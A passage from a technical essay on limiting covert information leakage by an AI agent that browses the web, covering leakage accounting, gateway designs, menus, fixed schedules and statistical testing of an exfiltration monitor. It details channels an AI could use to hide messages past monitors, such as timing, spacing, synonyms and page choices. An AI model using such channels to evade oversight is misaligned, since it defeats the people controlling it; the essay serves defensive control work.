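Leaving out a channel makes the total too low, so it is no longer an upper limit. If the company left out timing, for example, its ledger would show 1,325 bits instead of 1,448.

The same mistake matters much more once the company has dealt with the largest channels. Suppose a trusted component writes the queries without seeing the notes, the order of requests is fixed, and the gateway discards malformed requests. The ledger then lists only the answer and the page choices, for a total of 38 bits. The true total, including timing, is 161 bits, more than four times as high.

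In tests by Yuan and colleagues, rejected drafts exposed a hidden code. Those drafts are a real example of a channel that a ledger of the answers alone would have left out.

### Why separate leakage figures may not add up

Capacities add up because they count possibilities. Leakage, which is how much an observer learns about a particular secret, follows different rules. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, examined when the leakage of a whole system is at most the sum of the leakages of its parts. For a secret *S* and two channels with outputs *Y₁* and *Y₂*, the mutual information is

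I(S; Y₁,Y₂) = I(S;Y₁) + I(S;Y₂) − I(Y₁;Y₂) + I(Y₁;Y₂|S).

The negative term subtracts information that both channels carry. The last term adds information that appears only when the observer combines them. It is zero if one output gives no clue to the other for someone who already knows the secret. In that case, the sum of the separate leakages is a valid upper limit on the total leakage.

The condition fails in the earlier example, where a search provider and a website learn a secret only by comparing their bits. Each learns 0 bits alone, but the last term is 1 bit. Adding the capacities still gives a valid upper bound, because each channel can carry 1 bit and their sum of 2 bits is more than the 1 bit leaked.

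*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out the chain rule, which fixes this problem for mutual information. The rule adds up what each new output reveals to someone who has already seen all the earlier ones. In the example, the first bit reveals nothing and the second reveals 1 bit to someone who has seen the first, which gives the correct total of 1 bit.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try increases. The combined leakage of several channels can exceed the sum of their separate leakages, even when the channels are related only through the secret. In an example from Kawamoto and colleagues, an observer is 90% sure that a yes-or-no secret is "no", and receives signals that are each wrong 10% of the time. One signal can't improve the observer's best guess, so its leakage is 0. But two "yes" signals should change the guess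 to "yes". Overall, a second signal raises the chance of guessing correctly from 90% to 97.2%, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

Charges against a reference process can fail in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues analysed a protocol in which the cloud proposes a random word, and the user's device accepts or replaces it depending on private data. The data may change the probabilities of the final word only slightly, so a ledger that counts only this word would charge little. But the cloud also has the word it proposed. Without the private data, the device would accept every proposal, so any replacement proves that the data had an effect. Because the reference process never produces a replacement, the correct charge for the proposal and the final word together is infinite. Their own system, ADLER, avoids this problem by using proposals without randomness and drawing every word on the device.

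### When web pages reply

A web page can influence what the oracle sends next, for instance by suggesting a search. The page can also supply a shared code. Suppose a website publishes a numbered list of 1,000 sentences and the oracle refers to one of them by its number. The website's owner receives the meaning of a whole sentence, but the oracle has sent only 10 bits, because it could choose only from the 1,000 sentences on the list.

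Neither effect raises the session's total. The oracle still has 50,000⁸ possible queries at each search and ten pages to choose from at each fetch, whatever the earlier pages contained. A reply could raise the count only by giving the oracle more options, so the worked session fixes every list at ten results.

But replies can help outsiders make better use of the available bits. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,024, and a website can get the oracle to answer ten questions of the form "Is it larger than *x*?" If the website fixes all ten values of *x* in advance, it can only place the secret in one of 11 ranges, which gives it at most 3.5 bits. If it chooses each value after seeing the previous reply, it can identify the number and learn 10 bits. A ledger that counts ten yes-or-no replies records 10 bits in both cases.

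Kaneko and Baldwin found a comparable difference in their attacks on seven language models. When attackers adapted each query to the previous replies, doubling the leakage per query roughly halved the queries they needed. Attackers who only reworded a fixed set of instructions needed far more queries, and extra leakage helped them little or not at all.

The same researchers proved that *N* adaptive queries can leak at most *N* times the highest leakage from any single query. Their proof assumes that the model uses fresh randomness for every reply. An oracle violates this assumption if it remembers a random bit and uses it to disguise a secret in a later request. The bound from summing the channels' capacities doesn't depend on this assumption.

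Leakage is also harder to count when new secrets appear during a session. *Formal approaches to information hiding* gives the example of auctions, where secrets and public outputs affect each other. A bidder's next secret bid may depend on the bids already announced, so the two are correlated before the bidder reveals the new bid. Ordinary mutual information would count this correlation as leakage. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) proposes using directed information instead, which subtracts the dependence of each new secret on earlier outputs. The correction would matter for a browsing oracle if the company wrote new confidential notes in response to searches that outsiders had already seen.

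### Counting what the system reads as well as what it sends

A system can't leak more of a secret than it has learned. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use this fact to design a leakage limit. L3M is Amazon's software for running AI agents and controlling what they may do. The version described in September 2026 does not yet include the limit.

Under the design, each piece of data has a label for its kind, such as "payroll". L3M would count how many bytes of each kind enter an agent, and how many bytes the agent sends after reading that kind. For any kind *K*,

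leakage of K ≤ min(bytes of K that entered, bytes sent after reading K).

For example, if an agent holds 64 bytes of private data and sends two 50-byte requests, it sends 100 bytes in total. The limit is the smaller of 64 and 100, or 64 bytes. Applying the limit to each request separately would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, more than the agent held, so L3M has to compare the totals.

The part of the limit based on reading follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. The agent may rewrite, encrypt or repeat the 64 bytes, but it can't turn them into 100 bytes of information about the source.

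In the worked session, the oracle can send 181 bytes, so that is the limit if the laboratory notes are 50,000 bytes long. If the oracle has read only one 64-byte note, the limit is 64 bytes, and further searches don't raise it.

Each outgoing request counts in full against every kind of data the agent has read, since any byte could carry information from any of them. If an agent has read both payroll and medical records and sends 50 bytes, all 50 bytes count against each.

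If the company overlooks an outgoing channel, the count of what was sent may be too low, but the count of what entered is still a valid limit because the inequality covers everything the agent sends. Suppose an agent reads 64 bytes, sends 2 bytes of text and conveys another 15 bytes through the timing of its requests. If L3M counted only the text, it would set the limit at 2 bytes, although 17 could have left. Eisenach and colleagues exclude side channels from the attacks that L3M is meant to stop. When they calculate the leakage between a private agent and a public one, they note that the timing and number of messages must be counted or ruled out.

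The count of what entered fails if private data reaches the agent without passing the meter. L3M would treat incoming data as private if no rule covers it, but knowledge in the model's weights never passes the meter during a session. If the company had trained the model on old payroll files, the model might reveal salaries while L3M showed 0 bytes of payroll data entering. The company could count all of that training data as already read, but the figure would usually be so large that only the count of what was sent would matter.

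Like any measure of leakage, the limit doesn't count influence that involves no secret. An oracle that has read no private data has a limit of 0 bits, but it can still use all 1,448 bits of the session to influence others.

### Ten thousand sessions

Each additional session multiplies the number of possible traces again, so if each session can carry *C* bits, *n* sessions can carry *nC* bits. The table below shows how small allowances add up, assuming 8 bits per character and six characters per word, including the space.

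| Allowance per session | Total after 10,000 sessions | Equivalent in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 10,000 bits | 200 words |
| 5 bits (the answer alone) | 50,000 bits | 1,000 words |
| 38 bits (the answer and page choices) | 380,000 bits | 8,000 words |
| 1,448 bits (the full worked session) | 14.5 million bits | 300,000 words |

An allowance averaged over many sessions can be misleading. Suppose the oracle must follow a fixed script in all but 100 of its 10,000 sessions, and may send one bit in each of those 100. If the oracle chooses which sessions to use, it can send about 903 bits in total, 100 in the sessions themselves and another log₂ C(10,000, 100) ≈ 803 through the choice. An average of 0.01 bits per session counts only the first 100.

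Leaks add up across sessions when the oracle reads the same secret in each one. At 1 bit per session, 20 sessions are enough to reveal a random six-digit code. If each session involves a different customer's file, no file can leak more than one session's allowance. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate ledger for each private document and carrying it over from one answer to the next.

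L3M's count of what entered is useful here because it caps how much all the sessions together can reveal. Ten thousand sessions about the same 64-byte note can't reveal more than 64 bytes of it. Influence has no such cap, since each session gives the oracle another chance to affect someone's decision.

Agents may also save files in one session and read them in another. L3M would record how much private information went into a file and attach this figure to a fingerprint of the file's contents. It would then count that amount against any later reader. If the file had changed, the fingerprint would no longer match, and L3M would count the file's full size as private data.

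Adding up the leakage from each session can greatly overstate what an observer learns, because repeated observations often reveal the same thing. Kawamoto and colleagues calculated how much ten noisy observations leak about a secret with three possible values, two almost equally likely and the third very unlikely. Together, the observations leaked 0.13 bits of min-entropy, but their capacities added up to 4.11 bits, more than the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three values.

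Browsing records show a similar pattern. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, an eavesdropper could usually infer 6 to 10 personal traits with high accuracy after watching three sessions by the same simulated user, and 12 to 14 after seven. The number of traits grew proportionally less than the number of sessions. But these agents were doing ordinary research. An oracle trying to send a message could avoid repeating itself, so its ledger still has to count each session in full.

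### Copies of the system and pooled observers

Running several copies adds to the total just as running several sessions does. Ten copies of the oracle, each with a budget of 1,448 bits, can send 14,480 bits between them, just as two oracles that each choose from a list *L* can produce any pair in *L* × *L*. Twenty copies that can each send 1 bit about the same code could reveal all of it at once. They may not need to communicate with each other, because a web page that they all read could specify which part each copy should send. If each copy had a separate ledger, the ledgers would show every copy within its limit even if the copies had together revealed the whole code.

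Copies that pass work to each other create the opposite problem, because a ledger may count the same data twice. Suppose an agent gives a helper 64 bytes of private data, and the helper reads 10 more bytes and returns a 1,000-byte report. L3M would count only 10 new bytes against the first agent, since the agent already had the other 64.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested what happens when one observer collects information from several agents. They divided a private fact among the agents' records so that no agent could work it out alone. In one example, one agent had customers' names, another had their purchases, and a third had their insurance claims. Together, the records suggested that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one.

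When the agents only reasoned step by step before replying, the attacker obtained the private fact in over 60% of the sensitive cases. The attacker received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the test shows how readily the agents gave away their separate pieces. An attacker who had to find the plan might do worse.

One defence asked each agent to consider what the person asking might already know and want. It blocked 89 to 97% of sensitive queries, but only 53 to 62% of harmless tasks succeeded, compared with 64 to 76% under step-by-step reasoning. Another defence gave the agents a shared record of their questions and replies, and let any agent veto an answer. It blocked 86 to 90% of sensitive queries, and 66 to 70% of harmless tasks succeeded. The agents judged what the answers might reveal rather than counting bits, but the shared record let them consider what the attacker had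 already learned from the others.

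## Designing a gateway that enforces the budget

The channels in the worked session add up to 1,448 bits, but a ledger only records what the oracle sends. To enforce a smaller total, the company needs a gateway that can replace a request before anyone outside sees it. The same session can then carry as few as 45 bits on the live web, or 5 bits if the oracle searches a stored copy.

The procedure has four steps:

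1. Route every outgoing request, and the answer, through the gateway.
2. Remove any choice that the task doesn't need, such as the exact second of a request.
3. Charge for the remaining choices before sending anything.
4. Stop accepting choices when the budget runs out.

Routing all requests through the gateway comes first because the gateway can't count the information in a request that bypasses it. Removing choices about what the AI can send comes before counting because a choice the AI no longer has uses none of the budget.

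### A single way out

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which a gateway is an AI agent's only link to the outside world. The agent can't open a network connection. It sends the gateway a structured request, such as one to fetch a data file, and the gateway produces the web traffic. The gateway also keeps the passwords and login cookies, pads messages to standard sizes and controls their pace. If the description of an agent's task doesn't mention the network, the agent's environment contains no code for reaching it.

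The worked session can use an even narrower link, in which the oracle sends the gateway only a number, such as 7 for the seventh option on a list. The gateway writes the query, the address and the headers, so the oracle can't vary a request's spelling, capitalization or format.

In Eisenach and colleagues' design, the software that runs all the tools does the counting, so it covers a new tool as soon as someone adds it. The count only rises and never blocks anything. A separate check compares it with the limit, so a company can't accidentally make the count wrong by changing its limit.

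### The charging loop

A short loop can carry out the remaining steps:

```
remaining = budget - log2(number of permitted answers)

for each slot in the schedule:
    options = menu for this slot, built without private data
    cost = log2(number of options)
    if cost > remaining:
        options = [default option]
        cost = 0
    remaining = remaining - cost
    choice = oracle's pick, or the default if no valid pick arrives in time
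    send choice at the slot's fixed time

release the answer at closing time
```

The loop sets aside the answer's 5 bits at the start, so the oracle can always reply. With a budget of 45 bits, 40 are left for browsing. Each choice from a menu of 16 options uses 4 bits, so the oracle can make ten such choices.

The gateway deducts bits from the budget for each menu before the oracle picks from it. Suppose it offered 20 menus and instead deducted 4 bits only when the oracle picked something other than the default. A browsing budget of 40 bits would cover ten such picks, but the oracle could also choose which ten menus to use them on. That would allow about 10¹⁷ different traces, or 56.7 bits, almost 17 more than the budget.

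The default must be one of the 16 options so that a missed deadline looks like an ordinary choice. If the gateway sent a blank request instead, observers could distinguish 17 possibilities in each slot, and ten slots would carry 40.9 bits.

### What stopping reveals

Some gateways might deduct more from the budget for unusual queries, as the compression method does, and end the session when the budget runs out. If the session ends after 7 requests instead of 20, a network operator can infer that the oracle was sending unusual queries, even though they are encrypted. The stopping point can therefore carry up to 4.4 bits, as much as the number of requests can.

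The problem is worse if the amount counted against the budget depends on what the system reads. L3M's planned count rises as an agent reads confidential files, such as payroll data. If a gateway cut off web access when that count reached a limit, outsiders could tell from the time of the cutoff how quickly the agent had been reading those files.

A fixed session length prevents this. When the budget runs out, the gateway keeps sending default requests until the session ends, and only then releases the answer. The network operator sees the same number of requests in every session.

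The search provider can read the queries, so it might notice when the defaults begin. With the loop above, it learns nothing from this, because the charges depend only on the sizes of the menus, which the gateway builds without private data. An observer who knew the rules could predict the switch. Simulatable auditing keeps a database's refusals from revealing information in the same way.

If the charge depends on the query, the switch does carry some information. Suppose a session has up to *m* queries, and the gateway switches to defaults for good at the first query that the remaining budget can't cover. There are *m* + 1 possible switching points, counting the case where the switch never happens. For each one, at most 2ᴮ sequences of queries fit within a budget of *B* bits. The queries and the switch together therefore carry at most

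B + log₂(m + 1) bits.

For ten queries the extra amount is 3.5 bits, which the gateway can set aside at the start. The switch has to be permanent. If the gateway replaced only a query that would use too many bits and then let the oracle continue, the oracle could arrange the replacements in any of 2¹⁰ patterns and send up to 10 extra bits.

A fixed session length can be inefficient. *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* (Wei, Harris and colleagues) explains that making every run of a program last as long as the slowest one closes this channel in theory, but adds an enormous delay for most ordinary software. Cutting off runs that take too long adds less delay. The paper reports that Fuzz, a database system that does this, could have an overhead of 2.5 to 6 times and gave less accurate results. The company faces the same trade-off, because a long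 session wastes time on easy questions and a short one leaves hard questions unfinished.

### Fixed schedules, dummy requests and retries

A fixed schedule stops the oracle from sending information through the timing, number or order of its requests. For ten searches and ten fetches, the gateway could send a search at the start of every minute and a fetch 30 seconds later. If the oracle isn't ready, the gateway sends a dummy request. Every session then has the same pattern, so the 123 bits for timing and the 18 for order fall to zero.

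The gateway also has to keep to its schedule precisely. If it shares a machine with the oracle, heavy computing by the oracle could delay a request by a few milliseconds. An observer who could distinguish ten different lengths of delay would receive 3.3 bits per request, or 66 bits over the session. Running the gateway on separate hardware and having each request ready before its slot begins avoids this.

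Retries also need a fixed rule. An oracle that decides whether to retry a failed page can send 1 bit per failure, and a hostile website could fail repeatedly so that the oracle can send more. The gateway can instead retry once after ten seconds and, if that fails, tell the oracle that the page is unavailable. The retry then depends only on the website's behaviour, so it carries 0 bits from the oracle. But the oracle can't keep trying a page it badly needs.

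### Predictive mitigation

Fixed slots have to be long enough for slow requests, which wastes time on fast ones. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, describes a schedule that adapts, extending a method they introduced in 2010. A component called a mitigator predicts how long each response will take. If the response is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time. If it is late, the mitigator doubles its prediction and uses the slower schedule from then on. An observer learns from the timing only when predictions fail. There can't be many failures, because repeated doubling soon reaches the longest time a response can take.

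Their limit on the information in the timing is

log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1] bits,

where *M* is the number of requests, *R* is the number of request types that the mitigator predicts separately, and *T* is the longest possible response time. The remaining term, *l*, is the number of late responses a type can have before the mitigator starts basing its prediction on the late responses of all types together.

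In the worked session, we can apply the formula to the delay between receiving one reply and sending the next request. With a single type and a maximum delay of 15 seconds, the timing of the 20 requests could carry log₂ 21 × (4 + 1) = 22 bits. It could carry 123 bits if the oracle chose the slots, and 0 under a fixed schedule.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a web page that needs 49 requests to load. Treating all requests to the same host as one type gave two types and almost tripled the loading time. Also separating requests by kind of file gave seven types, added about 30% to the loading time, and had a limit of under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Treating every address as its own type was about as fast as using seven types, but its limit is roughly 4,900 bits by their formula.

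The average of less than 0.01 bits per request applies only to long runs. For the first 100 requests, the formula with seven types gives about 300 bits, or 3 bits each. A browsing session of 20 requests is too short to benefit much from the low long-run rate.

Wei and colleagues later tried to identify which of 200 popular websites a Chrome browser was opening, using only the total time the site took to open. With predictive mitigation, the correct site was among their top three guesses 10.7% of the time on average, but they could still identify close to 9% of the sites with over 90% accuracy. Sites whose opening time was close to one of the mitigator's predicted times were especially exposed, because small variations pushed some visits past the deadline and not others. A few sites were easier to identify with the mitigation than without it.

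This result is compatible with the mathematical limit, because identifying one of 200 sites takes only 7.6 bits and the limit allows hundreds. Random delays were also unreliable in the tests. One setting cut the attacker's accuracy from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses networks, but left it at 41.5% for the browser.

### Choosing from a menu

Timing is a small problem compared with the words of the queries, which make up 86% of the session's total. The company can reduce them by having the oracle choose from prepared queries. Eisenach and colleagues describe a general form of this arrangement as part of L3M's planned leakage limit:

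1. A private part, which can read confidential files but has no web access, sends a short starting message to a public part. The public part has web access but can't read the files.
2. The public part does some research and returns a menu of *N* options.
3. The private part replies with the number of the option it wants.

The reply carries at most log₂ *N* bits, no matter how many files the private part has read. Even if the public part then sends thousands of requests, by the data-processing inequality they can't reveal more about the files than the messages it received did.

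The starting message also counts toward the budget. If the private part writes 50 bytes, they can carry 400 bits, ten times as much as ten choices from 16 options. In the worked session, the public part can start from the company's own question, which the oracle did not help write. Every message also needs a fixed length and a fixed time. Any menu wording that the private part supplies counts as ordinary text.

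The count falls to 4 bits for every purpose only if a trusted component writes the menu of 16 options, using the question and the public search results. A public part that has never seen the laboratory notes can't leak them, but it may be no more trustworthy than the oracle. If it writes its own queries, it can still use 125 bits per query to influence people outside.

Menus can also limit what comes in. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, any of which might contain hostile instructions. A separate model with no access to anything else checks whether each report describes a certain kind of fault. The program converts the model's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats errors and timeouts as "unclear". As long as timing and failures reveal nothing more, a hostile report can send the agent at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, though it could still cause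 a wrong "no".

The main drawback of a menu is that the best query may not be on it, especially if the notes point to a compound that nobody outside the company is studying. Longer menus help and add few bits. Doubling the menu to 32 options adds only 1 bit per query, and even 1,024 options would take 10 bits per query instead of 125.

### Fetching every linked page

The gateway can hide which page the oracle wants by fetching all of them. Liang and colleagues built a version of this for ordinary agents, called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. It works in three stages:

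- The system fetches everything linked from a page, regardless of the user's question, and stores it.
- The agent follows links and reads pages within the stored material, which sends nothing outside.
- If the agent needs a page that isn't stored, the system fetches it along with other pages chosen independently, in random order.

This defence lowered SNOOP's F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 on StackExchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for facts about simulated users. Page fetches per question rose 4.3-fold, from 6.5 to 27.9. The language model's running time rose much less, from 224 to 285 seconds.

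This is a large reduction, but it isn't a bound. SNOOP still found 91% of the concepts the user had asked about, down from 92%, though the share of its guesses that were right fell from 87% to 29%. Someone who already knew a little about the user might be able to discard many of the wrong guesses.

The third stage also leaves the oracle a choice. Suppose it can request any of 1,000 pages, and the gateway adds nine others at random. An observer can narrow the choice to ten pages, so the request still carries log₂(1,000/10) = 6.6 bits, compared with 10 bits if the gateway fetched the oracle's page alone. A hostile oracle could request the same page again. The two random batches will usually have only that page in common, so the observer can identify it and receive the full 10 bits.

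The worked session can avoid this by using only the first two stages. The gateway fetches all ten results on each list, in the search provider's order, and doesn't let the oracle ask for anything else. The choice of page then carries 0 bits instead of 33. But the gateway has to make 100 fetches instead of 10, and the oracle can't follow a useful link to a page outside the results.

### Private information retrieval

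Private information retrieval is a way to get a record from a database without the database's operator learning which record it was. In a simple version, two servers hold identical copies of *N* records. To get record *i*, the gateway does the following:

1. It picks a random set of records, deciding whether to include each one by the equivalent of a coin toss.
2. It asks server A to combine the records in the set using XOR, an operation in which any record combined with itself cancels out.
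3. It asks server B to do the same with a slightly different set. If record *i* was in the original set, the gateway removes it, and otherwise adds it.
4. It combines the two replies. Every other record cancels out, which leaves record *i*.

Each server sees a random set that is equally likely whichever record the gateway wants, so neither server alone learns anything about the choice. If the servers compare their sets, they find the one record that differs and learn all log₂ *N* bits of the choice. Other versions use a single server and rely on encryption instead.

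The method assumes that whoever sends the request wants to keep it private, which may not be true of an oracle. Choosing one of 1,024 records takes 10 bits, but a request takes 1,024 bits because it lists whether each record is in a set that is meant to be random. If the oracle could choose that set, it could send server A a 1,024-bit message, over eight times the capacity of a free-text query. The gateway therefore has to make the random choices itself. It also has to fix the number and timing of requests, which the method doesn't hide.

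In the simple version, each server must read about half the database for every request. The servers also need special software, which ordinary search engines and websites don't offer. The method would be more practical for a fixed reference collection, such as a catalogue of chemical compounds held by two independent organizations.

### Searching a stored copy

If the company downloads a collection of pages in advance and the oracle searches it inside the boundary, no requests leave during the session. The oracle can write free-text queries and open pages at any time, because nobody outside sees the queries or when it opens a page. This removes 1,443 bits and leaves only the 5 bits in the answer.

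The company has to choose the pages without using the notes or consulting the oracle, and update them on a fixed timetable. If the oracle could ask for a missing page from an index of ten billion addresses, such as the one in OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT, each addition would carry 33 bits. Switching to the live web when the copy isn't good enough also sends a signal. If the oracle decides whether to switch, that decision carries 1 bit, on top of whatever the live session can carry.

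A stored copy does not protect the answer from hostile pages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT to stored pages, but that hostile instructions in the content it reads may still affect its behaviour or the accuracy of its answers. In the worked session, a stored page could still cause the oracle to name the wrong compound.

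### The reduced session

Combining these methods reduces the total. A trusted component writes 16 options for each query, so ten queries carry 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits instead of 1,249. A fixed schedule removes the 123 bits for timing and the 18 for order. It also removes the 20 bits for failures, because the gateway writes every request correctly and fills any empty slot with a default. Fetching every result removes the 33 bits for page choices.

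All of this fits in the original ten minutes. At the start of each minute, the gateway sends a search, then fetches the ten results at five-second intervals. That leaves about ten seconds to prepare the next menu and let the oracle choose from it.

| Design | Bits left | Freshness | Speed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original session | 1,448 | Live pages | Can finish early | Any query of eight words |
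| 16 prepared options per query | 239 | Live pages | Extra time to write each menu | May lack the best query |
| The same, with a fixed schedule | 78 | Live pages | Always takes ten minutes | No extra searches for a hard question |
| The same, fetching every result | 45 | Live pages | 110 requests instead of 20 | No links beyond the search results |
| Fixed stored copy | 5 | As old as the copy | No waiting for websites | Only the pages in the copy |

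In the strictest live design, outsiders can receive 40 of the 45 bits, which is still just enough for two random six-digit codes. Cutting each menu to four options would reduce the 40 bits to 20, enough for one code. Two options per query would reduce them to 10, but the oracle would have very little control over its own research.

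## Testing whether the bound holds

The 45-bit limit on the reduced session comes from counting the options that the gateway leaves open. This count proves the limit for anything the oracle could do, including tricks that nobody has thought of, as long as three assumptions are true. The assumptions are that every request passes through the gateway, no private data reaches the menus, and each request leaves exactly on time. A mistake in the gateway's code could make any of them false.

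Tests can find such mistakes. The company runs the system many times, tries to send a secret out, and measures how much of it arrives. If 60 bits get out in one session, the 45-bit bound is wrong. Even if nothing gets out, a method the testers didn't try might still succeed, so the result is only a lower limit on what can leak.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) describes a similar choice between calculating leakage from a system's known workings and estimating it from inputs and outputs. It notes that calculation is often impractical for large or complex systems. A language model is such a system, but a gateway can be small enough to analyse. The company can therefore prove a limit for the gateway's design and test the installed version.

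### Metere's monitor

The monitor that Metere published in May 2026 relies mainly on tests. It checks an AI agent's outgoing messages, on the assumption that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when. Text passes through the first nine stages below in order, and each of them can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message. The tenth stage runs separately.

| Stage | What it does |
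|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a standard order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords and values marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how many bits suspicious content could hide |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages with only cosmetic changes |
| Noise injector | Evens out spacing and repeated punctuation |
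| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one standard form |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the message |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay |
| Behavioral invariants | Limits the rate and volume of messages and can space them evenly |
| Cover traffic | Sends dummy messages |

By default, only the first two stages change or block anything. Most of the others log what they would have done, so the monitor doesn't disrupt legitimate messages on its first day. Cover traffic is off. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

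The monitor also keeps a ledger with a separate allowance of bits for each destination. The entropy scanner estimates how many bits a message could hide. For example, it counts up to 6 bits per character for base64, which writes arbitrary data using 64 ordinary symbols. When a destination's allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

The allowance refills at a set rate, so it limits how fast information leaves but not the total. Metere doesn't give a rate. At one bit per minute, each destination could receive 1,440 bits a day, almost as much as the original worked session. Ten destinations that pooled their data could receive ten times that.

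### Results with working encoders

Metere built programs that hide a random secret in a message and matching programs that try to recover the secret after the monitor has processed the message. Metere ran 20 trials for each combination of channel and setting. A reduction of 100% means that the recovered bits contained no information about the secret.

| Where the text encoders hid the secret | Reduction by default | Reduction with every stage enforcing |
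|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (two kinds), text-direction marks, look-alike letters, order of data fields | 100% for each | 100% for each |
| Number of spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms, base64 blocks | 0% for each | 100% for each |
| Time between messages | Not measured | 100% |
| Reported mean | 60.2% | 100% |

The nine default figures average 55.6%, not 60.2%. Metere says the mean covers eleven channels, but the published results list only ten. More importantly, four channels stayed fully open, which an average hides. The monitor flagged every trial on those four, so someone reading its logs could have noticed the leaks.

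Metere describes the canonicalizer as standardizing spaces, but in the tests, secrets hidden in the number of spaces got through by default.

Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. The one-second slots in the worked session are also a form of rounding, and they leave 123 bits. Metere closed the tested timing channel by keeping messages at least a fixed interval apart. But the agent in that test sent messages faster than this, so they queued up and left at regular intervals. A slower agent could send 1 bit per message by choosing to wait either one interval or two, unless dummy messages filled the gaps.

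Separate tests covered images and audio. Metere reports that, across all the tests, no hidden data was recovered from fourteen of the fifteen encoders under full enforcement. The exception hid data in the overall brightness of images, which the monitor can limit but not remove. Images and audio signed by a trusted program skip the monitor's cleaning.

### Estimating information from trials

Metere measures the mutual information between each bit sent and the bit recovered. The same method could check whether heavy computing by the oracle delays the gateway's requests. Suppose the company sends 100 test requests, half while the oracle is idle and half while it is busy. A recorder outside the boundary sorts them into the earlier and later half, relative to their scheduled times:

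| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle idle | 28 | 22 |
| Oracle busy | 22 | 28 |

Using these proportions as probabilities gives 0.0104 bits per request. This estimate is probably too high. Even if computing had no effect, chance would rarely put exactly 25 requests in each cell, and any imbalance produces a positive estimate. Mutual information is never negative, so these errors can't cancel out.

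For a table with *r* rows and *s* columns and *n* trials, the average excess is about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

as Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this amount. Here it is 0.0072 bits, which leaves an estimate of 0.0032.

The overestimate can be larger than the true mutual information. In Bâ's example of drivers' ages and the severity of their insurance claims, the true value is 0.014 bits, but an estimate from 100 records would be too high by about 0.043 bits on average.

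The company also checks whether the remaining link could be due to chance by converting the uncorrected estimate to nats and multiplying it by 2*n*. For a table with two rows and two columns, chance alone produces a result above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 100 requests give 1.4, so they don't establish a leak. The same proportions in 1,000 requests would give 14.4, which is strong evidence of a leak. The corrected estimate would then be 0.0097 bits per request, or about 1 bit over the 110 requests of the reduced session.

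A result below the threshold doesn't prove that the channel is closed. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) tests a processor for timing leaks and describes such results only as "consistent with no channel".

Metere applies the Miller–Madow correction and reports any negative result as zero. If capacity were instead estimated from the decoder's accuracy alone, a decoder that was only guessing but happened to be right 48% of the time would appear to receive 0.001 bits per bit sent. Metere doesn't state the length of the secrets, so readers can't tell how small a leak the tests could have detected. With 20 secrets, the correction would be 0.036 bits if each secret were one bit long, but only 0.001 bits if each were 32 bits long.

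### When there are too few trials

Larger tables need many more trials. If the company compared 32 possible answers with 32 possible secrets, an estimate from 10,000 trials would overstate the leakage by about 0.07 bits on average. With too few trials for the size of the table, the correction stops working. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, reports corrected estimates as low as −3.2 bits. An analyst would recognise a negative value as impossible, but Metere's method would turn it into zero, which looks like a perfect defence.

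*Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) explains that analysts can use the recorded runs to calculate confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. Guaranteed intervals can require a very large number of runs. For a table with two rows and two columns, a general formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) shows that about 265,000 runs are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.1 bits of the true value.

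Cherubin and colleagues measured how many trials several methods needed before their estimates of an observer's chance of guessing a secret stabilized. With 100 secrets and 100 outputs that had no useful pattern, every method needed about 10,000 trials. With 10,000 outputs, a method that treats similar outputs alike needed only 333 trials in one case, while simple counting needed 35,016. The same method needed more trials than counting in a case designed to mislead it. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend trying several methods, and they warn that none can guarantee an accurate estimate from a limited number of trials.

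Large leaks are also hard to measure without knowing how they work. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the data, the number of samples needed to confirm a leak grows exponentially with its size in bits. Nobody could confirm the 1,249 bits in the worked session's queries without such assumptions. Testers who choose the secret and know the encoding can avoid the problem by measuring one bit at a time, as Metere does.

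### What zero leaks can support

Sometimes the company only needs to know how often a leak occurs. If none occurs in *n* independent trials, then by the rule of three, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a leak | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

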